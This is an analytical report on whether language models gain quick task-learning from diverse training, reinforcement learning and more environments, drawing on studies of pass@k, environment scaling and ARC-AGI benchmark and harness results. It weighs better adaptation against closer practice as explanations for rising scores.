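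The training data in the two experiments is also narrow in different senses, which may be why they seem to disagree about diversity. Tables from a single website share a subject but can follow many different rules, so the model still has to use the examples. The 13 tasks in Min and colleagues' narrow set were all text classification, and a model can often recognise such a task from a single input.

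### The conjecture restated for reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning trains the model on correct answers. More recently, developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning with problems that a program can check. The model writes a solution, and the program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the model's code against tests. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

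Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, applied the conjecture to reinforcement learning. They argued that the field was where language modelling had been before GPT-3, because developers trained models on a few specialised environments and got abilities that failed outside them. They predicted that training on thousands of diverse environments would produce models capable of "quickly adapting to entirely new tasks". The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that was hiring engineers to work on such environments and so had a commercial interest in the prediction.

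The essay estimates how much training this would take, in terms of the time people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years of continuous work to do them. The model's reinforcement learning used around 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and Barnett and colleagues took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to be comparable to a leading model's pretraining. That thousandfold increase would require about 6,000 years of tasks if the computation per task stayed the same. They rounded this to 10,000 years, roughly the effort that went into a large software product such as Windows Server 2008.

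They proposed supplying the tasks through "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. The internet contains plenty of software to copy, and a computer can check the result. They expected this to produce models that are excellent programmers but might still be poor at management and at planning outside software.

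The argument's weakness is that its prediction depends on the diversity of training, but it estimates only the amount. Ten thousand years of copying software would supply a huge number of tasks of broadly one type. In experiments by Goddard and colleagues, training networks on more tasks from a narrow region did not improve their performance outside it. The comparison with GPT-3 is also weaker than it appears, because OpenAI never tested whether the variety of GPT-3's training text caused its few-shot ability.

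### From mathematics to other subjects

If reinforcement learning in one subject improved performance in others, developers might not need thousands of environments. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, a 2025 paper, reports that a model with 14 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning on 47,000 mathematics examples, also improved at other reasoning tasks and at tasks that need little reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate written solutions, often made them worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

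*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that models trained only on mathematics kept a more even range of skills with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, but gained little outside mathematics. Preserving existing skills is useful, but it falls far short of the general reasoning and quick adaptation that the conjecture predicts.

Some apparent transfer may also be recovery of lost ability. Developers often train models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that reasoning on out-of-distribution problems improved and then declined during supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning mainly restored what the model had lost. The best results often came partway through supervised fine-tuning. If researchers compare performance only from just before reinforcement learning, this recovery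 will look like a new gain.

The test tasks in the mathematics experiments were quite unlike the training tasks, so the results are relevant to how far the training generalizes. But the models were trained on a single subject, so the experiments cannot show what more diverse training would add.

### New abilities or old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

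$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The following invented example shows why k matters. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model four times more accurate on a single attempt, yet it can no longer solve problem B.

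Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, those trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Reinforcement learning had mostly made good solutions more frequent, and some rare ones had been lost.

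A model can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had answered correctly on a school mathematics test. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. They also tested programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

This resembles the distinction between recognising a task and learning it. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught these models which of their existing methods to use, which is poor evidence of new reasoning. It is still a large improvement for someone who needs one correct answer, because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is of little use unless something can check every attempt.

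The result does not refute the forecast by Barnett and colleagues. Yue and colleagues examined models trained on narrow sets of problems, such as 12,000 programming exercises, and tested them on problems from the same subject. They did not vary the diversity of the training problems. They themselves suggested that more training, or environments in which a model acts over many steps, might lead to new abilities.

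A 2026 reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reports a training procedure that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in models from three families. The procedure finds problems that the model almost never solves, even in many attempts. A teacher then provides guidance on these problems, and reinforcement learning makes the model's new methods reliable. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. But Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can gain new methods by imitating a stronger one, so the teacher's guidance may explain most of the improvement. DeepMind's AdA also needed a curriculum, and its largest version needed a teacher.

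### Varying the number of environments

A language model can also act in an environment, for example by using a booking system's commands to change a customer's flight. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" for several different things. It can mean collecting more attempts at the same tasks, such as the same flight changes; adding tasks under the same rules, such as new kinds of request; or building new worlds with different rules, such as a booking system whose commands have other effects. The paper argues that language agents usually train in a narrow set of fixed environments and often fail badly when the rules change. If so, only new worlds provide the kind of diversity these agents lack.

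*EnvFactory* (2026) tested the effect of the number of environments by training models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on 50, 75 or 85 tool-use environments. Performance on unseen tool-use tasks improved with more environments, but going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. The paper suggests that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. A simpler explanation is that the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. The smaller sets probably also contained fewer training tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. The test tasks were new, but they still involved using software tools over several turns.

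A comparison in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) controlled the amount of data better and used a test further from the training tasks. One copy of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. Another trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments, each exercising a different coding skill. The second copy did better on mathematics, which neither had practised, despite training on fewer problems. This favours diversity, but the second copy's problems were also artificial, which may have mattered as much as the number of environments. Training on 20,000 artificial problems from one environment would separate the two effects.

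These experiments used between four and 85 environments, while Barnett and colleagues predicted a change after thousands. In the image experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, general learning did not appear until the network had trained on about 8,000 tasks, so modest gains at a small scale can neither rule out nor confirm a sudden improvement later. A larger test would have to add new environments without adding training data.

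## Tests of current models on unfamiliar tasks

The developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't list the training tasks or vary them. But outsiders can still test a finished model on tasks it is unlikely to have been trained on. The best-known tests of this kind came from an argument about how to measure intelligence.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

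In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. This depends on its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the new situations differ from the practised ones). Leaving out several weights, each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

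$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, as with Solomonoff induction. But the fraction shows why he thought high scores after vast training prove little. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 100,000, the first is more intelligent by his definition.

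The conjecture is less demanding than Chollet's measure, because it only requires the inner loop to be quick. Chollet's measure also counts the outer loop, since whatever a network learned in training is either a prior or experience. GPT-3 could remove inserted symbols from words after a few examples, but only after training on 300 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 1,700 years to read that much. A network could therefore satisfy the conjecture and still do badly on Chollet's measure.

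One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it matters little here because the conjecture predicts quick learning.

### A puzzle with two examples

Chollet also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

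$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&4&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&5\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the solution for a new grid would be

$$\begin{pmatrix}7&0&0\\0&0&2\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\7&0&0\\1&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Neither example shows what happens when two coloured cells share a column. The rule "move every colour to the bottom row" fits both examples, but it would put the 7 and the 1 in the same cell. Most people would stack them because they know how solid objects behave. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic knowledge of objects, geometry and simple physics, so that having read more wouldn't help people or machines much.

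The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several steps or rules in one puzzle, and people need about five minutes.

### Practising for the puzzles

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest, an entry scored 53.5% using test-time training, which updates a network's weights again for the test.

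Akyürek, who had earlier shown that transformers can carry out gradient descent in their activations, studied test-time training with colleagues in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). Each puzzle has too few examples for ordinary fine-tuning, so their program makes more. It hides one of the example pairs and has the network predict it from the others, then does the same with rotated and reflected copies. After training briefly on this data, the network attempts the real question. The program then discards the changes to the weights before starting the next puzzle.

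This is an inner loop that uses fine-tuning, as MAML does. It learns from very few examples but needs much more computation than a single pass through the network. The same examples led to better answers once the weights could change, which suggests that in-context learning had left some of their useful information unused.

Small networks can also do well without being trained on text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a transformer from random weights for an hour and a half on one graphics processor, using the training puzzles and the test puzzles without their answers. It solved 44% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 17% on ARC-AGI-2 for a network with 75 million weights, also trained from scratch on ARC data.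 The company designed it around the two-dimensional layout of the grids.

A score of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of general reasoning. Vakde noted that every concept needed for the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so a solver mostly has to recombine familiar concepts. The much lower scores on ARC-AGI-2 suggest that these small networks have only a limited ability to do so.

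Developers can also use the public puzzles to prepare a much larger model. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent more puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of practice puzzles might then cover the possible rules so densely that the test would require little adaptation. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

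There is little published evidence that models have practised on millions of imitation ARC puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently learned ARC's colour code, but it could have done so from web pages about the puzzles, which had been public for years.

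### Long reasoning

Making language models larger was not enough to solve these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the latest models still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning first. This is evidence against the strongest version of the sufficiency claim, that learning to predict enough varied text would suffice. Scores rose when developers trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which lets a model propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another.

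The first large jump came in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It made six attempts at each, which took about 335,000 tokens and cost about $27 per puzzle. OpenAI also had it tested with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, which took 172 times as much computation.

Models at first did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's comparison of 2025 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 8.6%, and a version of o3 scored 6.5%. NVIDIA's team won that year's contest with 24%, using a network of 4 billion weights, artificial practice puzzles and test-time training. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 90%.

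Models can now solve most unseen puzzles of this type, which they couldn't do in 2024. They can usually find a new rule from a handful of examples, so the claim of quick adaptation holds for these puzzles if the earlier training isn't counted. The scores don't show how much a puzzle can differ from the practice puzzles before the models fail.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with interactive games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time, by pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by experimenting, as in XLand. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

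For example, a first level might contain a movable square, a wall and a differently coloured patch. The player learns which key moves the square in each direction by pressing them. Moving the square onto the patch might end the level, which shows the player the goal. A later level could add a switch that opens a gap in the wall, and the player would have to discover this before planning a route.

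The designers tried to make every game new. They tested whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games probably had too much in common. The 25 public games are for demonstration, and the 110 private games use a wider range of rules that overlap little with those of the public games. Random play should complete a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

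ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on their first encounter, not that a typical person could complete them all. Across 2,893 attempts, the median time was 7.4 minutes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that over 1,200 people completed more than 3,900 games in an earlier preview, most of them successfully.

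The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, its score for that level is

$$\left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. A total of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model completed 30% of the games.

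The following scores are for the standard test. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the score for Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.50% |
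| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the test came out, Opus 4.6 scored only 0.25% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. At the time, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best player of each game. It later switched to roughly the median successful player. A more lenient baseline can raise a low score, but this change is far too small to explain a rise from under 1% to 62.7%.

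### Memory between moves

Some of that rise came from how the models could use their memory. A harness is the software that shows the model each new grid and passes back its action. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write, but with OpenAI's models it discards the hidden reasoning that led to each action.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, which kept that reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3%, nearly five times the official 7.8%. But OpenAI's post is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

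ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on the private games with two harnesses. Its best score was 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% in the Standard harness. Astra still scored 96.7% with the memory features when its reasoning setting was "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% were comparing different tests.

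Under the Standard harness, a model loses its conclusions after each move and can build on them only if it has written them down. The harness therefore also tests how well a model takes notes, so the higher score should not be dismissed as an artefact. Chollet sensibly distinguishes general features that any customer can use, which he considers fair, from software that contains knowledge of the test, which he does not.

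Software of the second kind can be very misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, but on a less suitable game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness supplied a strategy that worked for some games, so the high score partly measured the researchers' own reasoning.

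Astra's notes are better evidence of learning than its score. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, which controls changed them, and a sequence of changes to make next. These facts were specific to the game, and it had to find them by playing. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for combat, then modelled moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened. This is task learning as this report uses the term, although search programs and mazes were surely familiar from training.

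### How the models compare with people

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that the games would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted the Foundation's prediction that people would still need fewer actions even after models could complete the games.

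But the comparison probably favours Astra. ARC Prize paid its players a fixed fee plus $5 for each completed game, with nothing extra for using fewer moves, so it made sense for them to press a few extra keys to learn what the keys did. The measure also doesn't count reasoning, and Astra could reason at length between moves. However, the baseline includes only people who finished the level, which makes it harder to beat. Astra's result is good evidence that it needs little interaction to learn such a game, but it doesn't rule out that people could have used fewer moves.

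Astra also cost far more than the human players. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus the bonuses.

None of this includes what the players and the model had learned before the test. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the researchers behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learned every standard technique. He would expect a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours to have a better career. He thought a head start from evolution might explain people's skill at seeing and moving, but not at mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

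The best reply is that the second student had already spent years reading, solving problems and noticing her own mistakes, so her 100 hours are closer to an inner loop than to the whole of her learning. It would be fairer to compare those hours with what a trained model needs to learn a new game or skill. On that comparison, Astra has matched or beaten most people in at least one setting.

The reply weakens Sutskever's example more than his general claim. A student's years of experience contain far less text than a language model's training, and she can keep learning for decades without losing her ability to adapt. People probably still learn much more efficiently by Chollet's measure, which counts all of that training. But the conjecture is about how quickly a trained system picks up a new task, and by that standard the gap has narrowed greatly and may have closed for short games with fixed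 rules.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Another way to test for general reasoning is to change one assumption of a task that models do well. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of their tasks was addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9. This is because 5 and 6 make one nine and two units, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1. Other tasks included chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero.

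GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the normal ones. This suggests that they had learned procedures they could partly adapt, but which still depended on familiar conditions. The altered sums are a milder form of the "fake arithmetic" that Nostalgebraist had proposed for GPT-3.

People would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that a system cannot reason. The size of the drop matters, and so does whether more time removes it. Wu and colleagues tested models released before developers trained models to reason at length, so their results may not apply to current ones.

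A more recent private test called Witness, by Guanghan Ning, contains interactive puzzle games like those of ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two other leading models. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

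A model that knows the rules before its first move has recognised the game, since it has not yet been able to learn from playing. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on data for this type of game. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so such training was possible, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it happened. Witness is also one person's benchmark, and the newer model's worse result on a single game could be due to chance.

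### Better adaptation or closer practice

A model can do better on an unfamiliar game because it has become able to learn games further from anything it practised, or because its developer has added training tasks closer to the test. We cannot tell which from the score alone, and without access to the training data we cannot measure how close the nearest training task was.

Past test results give some support to the second explanation. Models that did well on one format have repeatedly done badly on the next. o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, but a version of it scored only 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores then rose within months, once developers knew the format. A general ability to find new rules should have carried over better. However, each test was also meant to be harder than the last, and the Standard harness limited GPT-5.6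 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so the new formats don't fully explain the drops.

Astra's results are harder to explain by training on similar games. It completed nearly all of 55 private games whose rules overlapped little with those of the public ones, and in its notes it worked out details it could not have known in advance. Even if OpenAI had trained it on thousands of artificial games, it would still have had to combine familiar mechanics in new ways.

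The two explanations also overlap, because practice on thousands of similar games could have taught Astra a method that works on new ones, as happened in the image experiments by Kirsch and colleagues. That would support the conjecture, but it would not show how wide a range of tasks the method works on. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, a definite goal and no randomness, whereas the manager in Ngo's example has to decide what to aim for while the situation keeps changing.

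A better test would use several new formats that differ from known games by increasing amounts, and would compare older and newer models on the day each format came out, before anyone could train for it. Newer models would gain mainly on the most familiar formats if they had only practiced on more similar tasks, but would also gain on the least familiar ones if they had become better at adapting.
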